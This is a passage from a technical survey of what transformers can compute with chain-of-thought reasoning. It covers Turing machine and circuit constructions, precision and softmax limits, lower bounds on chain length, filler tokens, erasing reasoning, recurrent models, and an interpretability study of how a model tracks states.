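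Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea to simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape of cells, which can be as long as the computation needs. At each step, a head reads the symbol in one cell, writes a new symbol there, and moves one cell left or right. In their construction, each token the model generates records the new internal state, the symbol written, and the direction of the move. The tape never appears in the text, so the model has to reconstruct the symbol under the head from these records.

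The model first finds the head's position by adding up its moves. Attention gives the sum of these moves divided by the number of tokens so far, and the layer-norm hash removes the denominator. The model then finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was over the same cell and reads the symbol written at that step. If a work tape has no such step, the cell is still blank.

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
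|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | blank | a | right |
| 2 | 1 | blank | b | right |
| 3 | 2 | blank | c | left |
| 4 | 1 | b, from step 2 | d | right |
| 5 | 2 | c, from step 3 | e | left |
| 6 | 1 | d, from step 4 | … | … |

At step 6 the head is over cell 1, and the hash matches both step 2 and step 4, but the symbol from step 2 is out of date. The construction adds a small bonus to the scores of later tokens so that step 4 scores higher. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap between an exact match and a near miss, or a recent visit to the wrong cell could score higher than an older visit to the right one. For neighbouring numbers i − 1 and i, that gap is at least 1/(2i⁴), and the proof uses a bonus that stays below it.

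The model must also exclude the current token from the search, because that token always matches its own position and is the latest. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume strict causal masking, which lets each token attend only to tokens before it. Most real transformers also let a token attend to itself.

In this construction, the text works as memory in the everyday sense, because the model stores a value in it, does other things, and retrieves the value when it needs it again. Each generated token simulates one step of a Turing machine, so the model can compute anything the machine can compute in t steps by writing t tokens, plus the tokens for the output. What the model can compute therefore depends on how many steps it may write.

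### One logic gate per token

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from Li, Guo and Andreas) gives a second proof, based on circuits. It shows that if a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer of constant depth can solve it by writing on the order of T tokens, however deep the circuit is.

The transformer in the proof has two layers, and each token it writes is the output of one gate, 0 or 1. The wiring is in the position embeddings, the vectors a transformer adds to its input to mark each position. Each embedding contains the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. Attention in the first layer fetches the value of one input, attention in the second layer fetches the other, and the final MLP block computes

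$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, a and b are the input values, and c is 1 for an AND gate and 0 for a NOT gate. With c = 1 the result is 1 only if a and b are both 1. With c = 0 and b unused, it is 1 − a. Writing the result makes it available as an input to any later gate.

Tracking cups is a special case because a fixed number of gates can apply one swap to a row of cups. The number of tokens therefore grows in proportion to the number of swaps, although each swap takes many tokens rather than the one that Merrill and Sabharwal need.

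Li and colleagues also match positions differently, writing each gate number in binary as a string of +1s and −1s. They arrange the arithmetic so that a single differing bit makes the score the most negative number available, whose exponential rounds to zero. The margin between a match and a mismatch therefore doesn't shrink as the text grows, and a constant number of bits per activation is enough. The vectors get longer because larger gate numbers have more binary digits, but they grow slowly. A circuit with 1,000 inputs and gates in total needs vectors of 36 numbers.

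One limitation of the theorem is that it provides a separate transformer for each input length, because the position embeddings contain the circuit and each length has its own circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is the same at every length except that its precision increases.

### Experiments with and without written steps

Li and colleagues also trained transformers of various depths on four problems in three settings, using fresh random examples throughout. In the "base" setting, the model learned to give only the answer. In the "cot" setting, it learned to write the intermediate results first. In the "hint" setting, it learned to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions but never received them back as input. This setting controls for the extra information that the intermediate results provide during training.

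On permutations of five objects, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one number from five. With written steps, even shallow models solved the task well, though a chain counted as correct only if the model predicted every token in it.

The same pattern appeared in iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder modulo a prime. With written steps, a single-layer model was enough for this task. Cryptographers rely on a version of this problem having no parallel shortcut. Written steps also helped greatly in evaluating random logic circuits, especially for shallow models. Addition modulo 7 was the easy case. Shallow models in the hint setting could do it at moderate lengths, though models with written steps still did better on long lists.

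The hint results are good evidence that the gain comes from feeding the states back, not just from the extra training labels. They are weaker evidence for the circuit bound. Liu, Ash and colleagues got silent models to track five objects, so a silent model that stays at chance on a fairly short list may have failed to learn a solution that exists.

### What "arbitrarily long" assumes

Both theorems are about lists with no upper limit on their length, and no real model meets their assumptions at every length.

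Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits of precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The scores of neighbouring positions differ by only about 1/(2i⁴), so telling them apart takes roughly 41 bits at position 1,000 and 81 bits at position 1,000,000. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a query for position 65 already gives positions 64 and 65 the same score after rounding. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in large models, has no number between 0.9961 and 1, so rounding the scores to this format would make swap 5 tie with swap 4 in the table above.

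Counting is also difficult. Li and colleagues point out that bfloat16 can't represent any number between 256 and 258. A model that uses it, such as Llama 2, therefore can't spread its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens.

The proof also idealises attention by giving all the weight to the position with the highest score, or splitting it evenly among ties. Real transformers use softmax, which gives each position a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. With the six scores in the table, softmax would return a nearly even mixture of all six swaps. To put 99% of the weight on swap 4, the model would have to multiply the scores by about 4,000. At position 100 of a longer list, it would have to multiply them by about a billion.

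Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, make the same objection to such constructions in general, because the scaling they need grows as a power of the context length and leads to unrealistically large weights. Their construction simulates Turing machines with softmax attention and heavy rounding. Like Li and colleagues, they encode positions in binary, and they add MLP blocks that correct slightly wrong values to −1, 0 or 1. They calculate that this design can safely use bfloat16 rounding for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but the number of layers and the width must grow with the logarithm of the context length.

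Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, keep the number of layers fixed and also use softmax, with attention scores multiplied by the logarithm of the text's length. Because softmax makes it hard to locate a Turing machine's head, they instead simulate a counter machine, which stores everything in a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, but far more slowly. For inputs of arbitrary form, the construction also needs a way to adjust attention by the distance between tokens, without which it can't even recognise palindromes.

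The table follows a comparison by Brösamle and Eckstein and shows how fast each requirement grows when the model simulates t steps of a Turing machine.

| Construction | Attention | Layers | Width | Bits per number | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | idealised | fixed | fixed | log t | t |
| Li and colleagues | softmax | fixed | log t | fixed | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | fixed | fixed | t | exponential in t |
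| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log t | log t | log log t | t |

Each of these designs lets some part of the model grow with the length of the computation. The growth is slow in Merrill and Sabharwal's design and in Brösamle and Eckstein's. Li and colleagues' model grows much faster than its width suggests. Its position embeddings store the whole circuit, so its number of parameters rises slightly faster than t. Therefore, "arbitrarily long" means that for any given length, some model can follow a list that long, not that one model with fixed layers, width and number format can follow lists of every length.

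The changed normalisation is a smaller worry. Standard transformers normalise the whole vector on entering a block, whereas the hash requires the model to normalise a few chosen numbers separately. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that the way one models layer normalisation can drastically change what a transformer can express. But Li and colleagues show that their own construction still works with ordinary normalisation if each number is replaced by a balanced group of four, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) for 1, because normalisation leaves these groups unchanged.

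The swaps and the rows must all fit in the context window, the longest text a model can read at once. If each swap and each row takes one token, a window of 256,000 tokens holds about 128,000 swaps. It holds far fewer if each row is written as five letters.

Once the model has written the latest row, it can discard the earlier rows and the swaps it has already applied. Brösamle and Eckstein prove a general version of this for models that periodically write a summary of the current state and continue from the summary alone. The context then needs to be only as long as the machine's memory requires, however many steps the machine runs.

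In one test on Sudoku, small transformers were trained to imitate a solver that guesses and backtracks. The solver's state fits in a short summary, which the model wrote after about every 512 tokens of work. A 12-layer model trained on puzzles with solutions of up to 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of a random test sample. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between 1 million and 9 million tokens.

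### Expressible and learnable

All these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal say their constructions don't show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

Jiang and colleagues partly close this gap by proving that an idealised learner, which is biased towards simpler transformers, will find a solution that works at every length once its training examples are long enough. However, this learner is a mathematical abstraction, not the gradient descent that people use to train real models.

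The Sudoku experiments are a more practical check, because the theories imply different remedies when a model fails. Without summaries, a six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before it reached that length. Using 32-bit activations made almost no difference, although it should have helped if the problem was precision, as the constructions with growing precision would suggest. Adding two layers fixed the problem, in line with Brösamle and Eckstein's own theory. But the experiments cover one task and one family of small models, and extra layers help with many things besides matching positions. Brösamle and Eckstein also concede that transformers are hard to train on automata, so training falls short of even the silent tracking that their more realistic theorem shows is possible.

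## How many written steps are needed and what they must contain

Writing one row per swap is enough, but it may be more than a model needs. Merrill and Sabharwal bound what a transformer can do with a budget of t(n) written tokens, where n is the length of the input. Let CoT(t) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer solves within that budget. Let TIME(t) and SPACE(s) be the sets that a Turing machine solves in t steps or with s tape cells, ignoring constant factors. Then

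$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count either.

The first inclusion comes from the Turing machine construction, which writes one token per step. The other two come from simulating the transformer on an ordinary computer. Each of the transformer's n + t tokens attends to all the tokens before it, so the simulation takes roughly (n + t)² operations. The computer must store the t written tokens, but it can recompute everything else when needed, using only about log n more memory cells.

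### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial budgets

For 1,024 swaps, a logarithmic budget is about ten tokens, or some fixed multiple of ten. Merrill and Sabharwal's space bound shows that this isn't enough to solve directed graph connectivity (whether you can get from one point to another by following one-way links), unless two complexity classes are equal, and most theorists think they differ. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve.

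According to *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues proved the stronger result that a transformer with logarithmic precision stays inside TC0 if the length of its chain is logarithmic in the input length n. The number of possible chains is then polynomial in n. For example, ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 chains. A constant-depth circuit can therefore test all the chains at once and pick the one the model would have written. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, following five cups takes more than a logarithmic number of written tokens.

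A linear number of written steps is enough to simulate every finite automaton, including the one that tracks the cups. The time bound implies that it isn't enough for all context-free languages (those defined by grammars with nested structure) unless a computer can parse them in roughly n² time. A quadratic number of steps is enough for directed graph connectivity. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

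These results assume a model that can use what it writes. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models with fixed precision and no information about token positions. If such a model writes forever, it eventually repeats a loop of tokens. It can recognise only properties that don't depend on the order of the input, so it can't follow the cups however much it writes.

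### One written state every 32 updates

A model can write fewer states if it does more work between them without writing it down. If it writes the row only after every 32nd of 1,024 swaps, it writes 32 rows. For each one, it has to combine 32 swaps into a single rearrangement, which takes five rounds of pairing.

All the swaps are in the prompt, so the model can do this before it writes anything. After five rounds, the activations at swap 32 hold the combined effect of swaps 1 to 32, those at swap 64 hold the combined effect of swaps 33 to 64, and so on. To write the k-th row, the model fetches the combined effect stored at swap 32k and applies it to the last row it wrote.

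| Swaps per written row | Rows written | Rounds of pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 4 | 256 | 2 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 |
| 256 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 |

Wider spacing reduces the number of tokens the model must generate one after another, but it requires more layers. Each halving of the number of rows requires one more round. The first five rounds eliminate 992 rows, and the next five eliminate only 31 more. The formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to small models on the A5 problem gives about 8 layers for 32 updates and about 32 layers for 1,024, though the second figure may lie well outside the range where the fit holds. Wider spacing also makes the text harder to check, because with rows 32 swaps apart, a reader has to redo 32 swaps to verify each one.

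In theory, the spacing can grow slowly with the list while the depth stays fixed. There are only polynomially many possible blocks of log n swaps, so a constant-depth circuit can look up each block's result in a table. This is impractical because the table for blocks of ten swaps would need ten billion entries.

Training can also teach a model to do steps internally instead of writing them out. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a procedure that replaces the first half of the reasoning tokens with blanks, then the first three quarters, then seven eighths. Here too, each halving of the remaining text makes the model rely on hidden results one layer deeper.

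Small transformers trained on the light switch problem can skip far fewer states between written ones than the table allows. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained them on lists of up to 500 settings, with chains that gave only every k-th state. The models succeeded only when k was about 3 or less. A suitable transformer could solve this problem by counting, with no chain at all, so the failure at larger k comes from what the models learned. Amiri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sensitivity: changing any one setting changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin had shown earlier that a transformer can represent such functions on long inputs only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds.

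### Lower bounds on the number of steps

Amiri and colleagues also prove that some problems need long chains. Their proofs don't rely on any unproven conjecture, but they do assume unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the single position with the highest score. Under this assumption, the light switch problem needs a number of written steps proportional to the length N of the list.

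The whole input determines which position an attention head reads, so one head can detect whether a million bits include a 0 by giving 0s a higher score. Reading one position per head therefore doesn't by itself imply that covering N settings takes many steps.

The proof gets round this by distracting the heads:

1. Fix a small fraction of the settings so that the heads' attention falls mostly on fixed positions. Each activation then depends on at most c of the settings that are still free, where c does not grow with N.
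2. Each written token now depends on only a limited number of free settings. Fix those too.
3. If the number of written tokens grows more slowly than N, most settings are still free, yet the whole chain and the answer can no longer change.
4. But flipping any free setting ought to change the answer, so no such short chain can be correct.

The same argument works for majority, the problem of deciding whether a list has more 1s than 0s, because fixing a tenth of the entries can't always determine the answer. Amiri and colleagues prove linear bounds for finding a median and for the middle digit of a product, and a bound of |E| log |V| for reachability in a graph with |E| links and |V| points. With unique hard attention, simulating a finite automaton requires either no chain or one of at least linear length, and tracking three cups or five cups requires a linear chain.

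Tomlinson and colleagues prove linear bounds under a different assumption, a limit on communication. For any point in the text, their model may produce the next token using everything after that point, but only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of attended tokens from before it. Majority needs a linear number of written steps in this model because a fixed number of bits can't hold a count that may run to n. Reachability needs a number of steps proportional to the number of links.

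Neither the light switch nor the cups need a chain here. One bit can record whether the light is on at the cut, seven can record any of the 120 rows of cups, and this setup doesn't limit computation on either side of the cut. It therefore measures how much a model must remember about the text before the cut, not the depth limit that makes five cups hard for transformers.

| Problem | One position per head | Averaging attention, logarithmic precision | Limited communication |
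|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | linear | no chain needed | no chain needed |
| Majority | linear | no chain needed | linear |
| Five cups | linear | more than logarithmic, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | no chain needed |
| Graph reachability | \|E\| log \|V\| | more than logarithmic, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | linear in the number of links |

Real transformers use softmax attention, which the third column describes better than the second. For five cups, a linear chain is known to work, while the conjecture implies only that the chain must be at least slightly longer than logarithmic, so the gap is wide. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other attention model allows much shorter chains that a transformer could also learn. Their bounds concern the worst case, so shorter chains might work on most inputs.

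The number of written steps needed doesn't always grow with the length of the input. In pointer chasing, the input is a table that gives, for each number from 1 to n, the next number to visit. Tomlinson and colleagues show that following κ pointers takes only κ written steps, however long the table is. A story with a thousand sentences might likewise need only a few written states, if the model can find the relevant sentence at each step.

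They also measured how much text OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generated on majority, reachability and a problem about triples of numbers, with sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning, it stayed near perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly linearly. This fits the bounds but is only weak evidence for them, since a model that habitually works through a list item by item would show the same growth. Their experiment capping the length of the written reasoning is more informative. Limits of 50 and 100 words lowered accuracy on triples and reachability as the problems grew, while 200 words were enough even at size 101.

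The Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer support lower bounds on chain length. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some c > 0. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) used it to argue that a chain of thought for SAT must be exponentially long. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, as Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow points out that a result that assumed the hypothesis may still be true for other reasons. For 3-SAT, though, the new algorithm gives a chain of less than exponential length, because TIME(t) is contained in CoT(t). That chain is still far longer than any polynomial, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-length chain exists. The bounds in the table do not use the hypothesis.

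### Filler tokens

Extra tokens add depth only if they carry results back to the first layer. A *filler token*, such as a dot, has content unrelated to the problem, so it adds parallel computation without adding depth.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found a task where a model needs parallel work. In their version of the 3SUM problem, the model must decide whether any three items in a list, each a short tuple of digits, add up to zero modulo 10. The model can add up one pair of items at each dot, then use the next layer to look for a third item that completes each sum. A four-layer transformer got 100% on lists of 12 items with dots and 66% without, which was close to guessing.

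Pfau and colleagues found it hard to train models to use the dots. Training on filler alone gave no benefit. The models succeeded when half the training examples had written reasoning that broke the problem into independent pairs. When the written reasoning was serial, with later steps depending on earlier ones, eight of nine training runs learned nothing that carried over to the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from filler.

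Newer models benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics when it had to answer without reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) report that filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. One system includes ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. To solve it, the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164, each from the value before.

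This looks like serial computation carried out over the filler dots, so Brauer and colleagues checked where the intermediate values appear in the activations. With dots, the values appeared at successively deeper layers, in the same order as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to have helped the model carry out a short chain that already fit within its layers. The result doesn't suggest that dots would let it follow a chain too long for those layers.

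The theory gives the same limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. Each problem in TC0 corresponds to a logical formula about positions in the input. If the formula has $k$ variables and the input has $n$ positions, there are $n^k$ ways to assign positions to the variables, and the proof uses one blank to store results for each assignment. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula for all assignments at once. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no polynomial number of blanks lets a fixed-depth transformer track five cups. Repeating a block of layers still helps, as it does without blanks.

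Merrill and Sabharwal's proof again idealises attention. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that softmax attention gives the same result if the model's parameters may depend in a simple way on input length. Making the model wider does not change what it can solve, but with a constant number of bits of precision, padded transformers can solve only the problems in AC0, which does not include even the light switch. In the hard-attention model of Amiri and colleagues, the number of dots needed for the light switch would grow faster than any polynomial in N, although a linear number of written states is enough.

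### What the model can erase

A written state has to contain enough for the model to continue correctly, and anything beyond that is dispensable. Yang and colleagues make this precise with a function s that shortens a text x. Write π(x) for the next token after x. Then s must satisfy

$$\pi(s(x)) = \pi(x), \qquad s(x) = s(x') \Rightarrow s(xy) = s(x'y), \qquad s(s(x)) = s(x)$$

The first condition means that shortening the text doesn't change the next token. The second means that if two texts shorten to the same thing, they still do when the same continuation y is added to both, so s has discarded nothing that matters later. The third means that shortening a second time changes nothing more. For the cups, s keeps the latest row and the swaps still to come. For a Turing machine, it has to keep the whole tape and the position of the head, and some of the symbols on the tape may date from the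 first steps.

The PENCIL system lets a model erase finished reasoning. The model writes one marker when it starts a piece of work, a second when it is ready to give the result, and a third after the result. A simple program then deletes the work and the markers but keeps the result. Because pieces of work can nest, the model can explore one branch of a problem, keep only the result, and go on to the next branch.

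Erasing too often adds many tokens, because each time the model has to write out what it needs to keep. Suppose the state takes 1,000 tokens. Summarising after every step would add 1,000 tokens per step. If the model waits until the text is twice as long as the state, it can write 1,000 one-token steps and then one 1,000-token summary, an average of two tokens per step. Yang and colleagues prove that, with this schedule, a fixed transformer can simulate a Turing machine that runs for T steps and uses S cells by writing on the order of T tokens, while keeping the text to at most on the order of S tokens at any time.

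On logical formulas with ten variables, some marked "for all" and others "there exists", erasing parts of the written reasoning cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. In a puzzle about five houses, a 25-million-parameter model answered 97% of questions correctly with erasing and 25% with ordinary chain of thought. Both versions had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the full reasoning for such a puzzle can run to 151,192, so the comparison favors erasing. It shows how much space erasing saves, but it doesn't show that shorter text makes a model reason better.

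Erasing is safe only if the model can identify what it will need later. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's rule with an external memory that the model can read.

### Recurrent models that write

Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, keep even less of the text than PENCIL does. They compress everything they read into a memory of fixed size and never look back at the text. *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2025) examines whether chain of thought makes up for this. Chain of thought does extend what these models can compute, since with a polynomial number of written steps, a recurrent model of constant size can simulate any Turing machine that needs only logarithmic space.

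But even with written reasoning, a recurrent model of constant size can't retrieve items from a list of any length. One of Wen and colleagues' test problems is to read a long list and then name the i-th item, which a transformer of constant size can do however long the list is.

The cup example shows why writing doesn't help. Recording 1,024 swaps, with ten possibilities for each, takes about 3,400 bits. If a model's memory is smaller than that, at least two different lists of swaps leave it with identical contents, and from then on it writes the same text for both. Different lists require different rows, so the model can't read all the swaps first and then write the correct rows for every list. It could still write each row as soon as it reads the swap, because it then doesn't need to recall earlier swaps. Real recurrent models have much larger memories, but a long enough list will exceed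 any fixed size.

Retrieval can also matter in problems that don't appear to involve it. Wen and colleagues prove that recurrent models, even with chain of thought, can't decide whether a graph is a tree (connected, with no loops). They trained small Mamba models and transformers on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points. Neither could do the task without written reasoning. With it, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. All the models were almost perfect when they could also search the input and get back the matching part.

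In theory, a recurrent model with chain of thought can solve every problem in P if it has a search tool of this kind or a single transformer layer added at the end of the network. The transformer layer is enough because its attention can find the update needed to write the next state.

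## What a trained transformer computes at each written step

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to solve word problems by writing out each state, then traced the computation of each new state down to individual neurons.

### Nine models and three groups

Like Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, they compared A5 with two easier groups: Z60 (addition modulo 60), which is commutative, and A4 × Z5, which is solvable but not commutative. All three groups have 60 elements, and so 60 possible states, so only the multiplication differs.

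Every model in the comparison had a single layer and vectors of 512 numbers. One was a GPT-2-style transformer that wrote each state. Its eight rivals were:

- the same transformer without written states
- a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps
- the state-space models S4 and Mamba
- a looped transformer, which applies its layer repeatedly, and a transformer with built-in recurrence
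- a transformer that generates "pause" tokens with no content

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on a million sequences of one length, then on longer ones, from 5 updates up to 100. A sequence counted as correct only if every state in it was correct. Seven of the eight comparison models were trained to label each update with the state that followed it, so they had the same training labels as the model that wrote its states. The eighth, the pause transformer, generated text.

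The transformer with written states and the LSTM were almost perfect at every length on all three groups. The silent transformer, S4 and Mamba failed on longer lists from A5. Pauses, loops and built-in recurrence let transformers handle somewhat longer lists before accuracy dropped. Zhang and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that models confined to TC0 also failed to learn long lists from A4 × Z5, even though that problem is in TC0.

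This comparison puts silent tracking at a disadvantage, because a single layer leaves almost no depth for combining updates. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained deeper silent transformers that tracked A5 at length 100. Using one length at a time also makes the task easier for the model that writes. If every list has n updates, the next update is always n tokens before the latest written state, so an attention head can find it by looking a fixed distance back. With lists of mixed lengths, the model has to compute the distance.

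### Lists that mix updates

A model could reach high accuracy by using a shortcut that relies only on the list of updates, like those that Liu, Ash and colleagues' silent models learned for the light switch.

To test for such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues divided each group into subsets. For A5, these were the 20 rearrangements that cycle three cups, the 24 that cycle all five, and the remaining 16. Each training list took its updates from one subset, while the test lists drew from all 60 elements. Combining updates from any one subset can produce the whole group, so all 60 states still occurred in training. Only the test lists mixed updates from different subsets.

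The transformer with written states handled the mixed lists perfectly in all three groups. A method that relied on patterns in unmixed lists would have failed, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model also uses the states it has written.

The LSTM failed this test, even though it updates an internal state at every token and has no obvious need for a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the format is responsible, because the transformer's text includes every group element as a written state, while the LSTM reads only updates. If that is right, some of the transformer's success may come from having seen all the tokens rather than from a better algorithm. They also acknowledge that the test can't rule out other shortcuts, so they examined the model's internal workings.

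### Fetching the update and applying it

The model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11) and was trained on A5 lists of 2 to 20 updates until it reached 99% accuracy. If a list has ten updates and the model has written four states, the next state $q_5$ depends only on the update $m_5$ and the last written state $q_4$.

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that matter, replacing one MLP block or attention head at a time with its activation from a prompt that leads to a different next state q′. Their measure of the effect is

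$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(q') - P(q')}{P(q')} + \frac{P(q) - P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right]$$

where P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion. The first term is the relative gain of the state from the other prompt, and the second compares the original state's loss with the probability it has left. An accurate model gives q′ almost no probability to begin with, so even a small absolute gain produces a large number. The measure is therefore better for ranking components than for dividing up the credit.

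Two places stood out at every step. The layer 0 MLP block, at the position of the next update, puts the update into a form that later layers can use. The late MLP blocks, at the position of the last written state, carry out the transition.

Patching individual attention heads had little effect, even though only attention can bring the update from the prompt to the last written state. Zhang and colleagues found heads that do this directly. Other heads did it indirectly, through the separator between the updates and the states. Information about all the updates collected there, and later positions retrieved it.

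The earlier version of the study also reports an experiment that blocked attention from the last state to the next update. Normally, a probe could read the update from the middle and later layers at the last position with over 90% accuracy, but blocking this direct path reduced accuracy to almost zero. The study suggests that information from the direct path determines which update the other heads pick out at the separator. If several heads carry the same information, replacing one of them would change little, which may be why patching single heads made attention look unimportant.

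The researchers used the logit lens to see which blocks produce the answer. This method converts an intermediate vector into scores for output tokens as if the vector came from the last layer. The model's final step turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The last three MLP blocks raised the score of the correct next state the most, and the block in layer 11 accounted for 72% of the increase on average. This figure includes only what each block adds directly to the score. If an earlier block computed much of the answer in a form that layer 11 then converted, little of the increase would be attributed to the earlier block.

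### Neurons sorted by state

With 60 possible updates and 60 possible previous states, there are 3,600 pairs, and 60 of them lead to each next state. Merrill and Sabharwal's lookup uses one hidden unit per pair. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has only 3,072 neurons, so no single block could implement it. Zhang and colleagues found instead that many neurons in late layers respond to groups of pairs that lead to the same next state.

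They assigned neurons to states as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for each of the 3,600 pairs.
2. Multiply each activation by how much the neuron's output raises the logit of the state that the pair leads to.
3. Take the 60 pairs with the highest products.
4. Assign the neuron to a state if at least 20% of those pairs lead to it.

By this test, 90.0% of the neurons in layer 11 belonged to a state, compared with 79.6% in layer 10 and 38.7% in layer 9. For about 15.5% of the neurons in layer 11, all 60 pairs led to the same state.

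The threshold is low, since a neuron can qualify even if 48 of its 60 pairs lead to other states. Zhang and colleagues defend it by pointing out that 60 pairs chosen at random would match a given state only 1.7% of the time. But the multiplication in step 2 makes matches much more likely. A neuron equally active for all 3,600 pairs would get a perfect score, because the 60 pairs leading to the state it promotes most would share the highest product. So these percentages are good evidence that late neurons promote particular states, but weaker evidence that each is active only when its state comes next.

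### Compression and distinction

Their next measures avoid this problem because they depend only on which neurons are active. Write $N_p$ for the set of neurons active on prompt p. For two prompts that lead to the same next state,

$$\mathrm{Compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

and for two prompts that lead to different next states,

$$\mathrm{Distinction} = 1 - \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

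If two prompts each activate 100 neurons and have 90 in common, their overlap is 90/110, or 0.82. An overlap this high would show good compression if the prompts lead to the same state, but poor distinction if they lead to different states. A perfect automaton would score 1 on both measures, because it represents all prompts that lead to the same state identically and distinguishes them from prompts that lead to other states.

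The average score was 0.991 on A5, and 0.992 and 0.997 on the other two groups. A larger GPT-2 model gave a similar result.

Zhang and colleagues report that both measures were close to 1, but the combined average isn't enough to show this. Each of the 3,600 prompts shares its next state with only 59 others, so if the average counts all comparisons equally, distinction makes up more than 98% of it. With perfect distinction, the average could then reach 0.991 even if compression was only about 0.45.

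The model may also represent the same state differently at different steps. About 80% of the most active neurons in layer 11 belonged to the correct next state, but these were only about a quarter of the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the neurons active for a given state can vary between steps. In an automaton, by contrast, a state is the same regardless of how many updates precede it. The compression scores don't test for this variation because they compare prompts at the same step.

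These neurons are just below the output, and the next state is also the next token. In any model that predicts this token correctly, activations so close to the output are likely to be similar for the same token and different for different ones. High scores therefore show that the model has grouped the 3,600 pairs by result, and so has learned the transition function, but not that it carries a running state from step to step in its activations. That wouldn't be necessary if the model can read the state from the text.

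### False states

Changing the written states gives more direct evidence of this. When Zhang and colleagues falsified a state other than the latest one, the model still predicted the next state almost perfectly. The latest state and the next update were enough, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. When they falsified the latest state, accuracy fell to 0.017.

That is about one in 60, the same as guessing. The low score shows that the model uses the latest state, but not whether it guessed or correctly applied the update to the false state. Applying one permutation to two different rows of cups always gives two different rows, so a model that correctly updated the false state would never produce the true next state. To show that the model applied the right update, one would have to compare its output with the state that follows from the false one.

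Training on chains with a false latest state raised accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896. The model could reach the higher accuracy because the true state was still in its activations. It had already computed the true $q_{i-1}$ when it processed $q_{i-2}$, because it had to predict the next state.

Probes supported this explanation. At the last position, the false state remained readable until the final layer, where the true next state became readable with 94.3% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the position of $q_{i-2}$ in that layer, that accuracy fell from above 90% to almost zero. Blocking the same attention made little difference to a model trained without false states.

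Training on errors thus made the model more accurate by making it depend less on the written text. This remedy needs a correct value from the previous step, because if the model had miscalculated $q_{i-1}$ itself, its activations would contain the same mistake as the text.

### Skipped states

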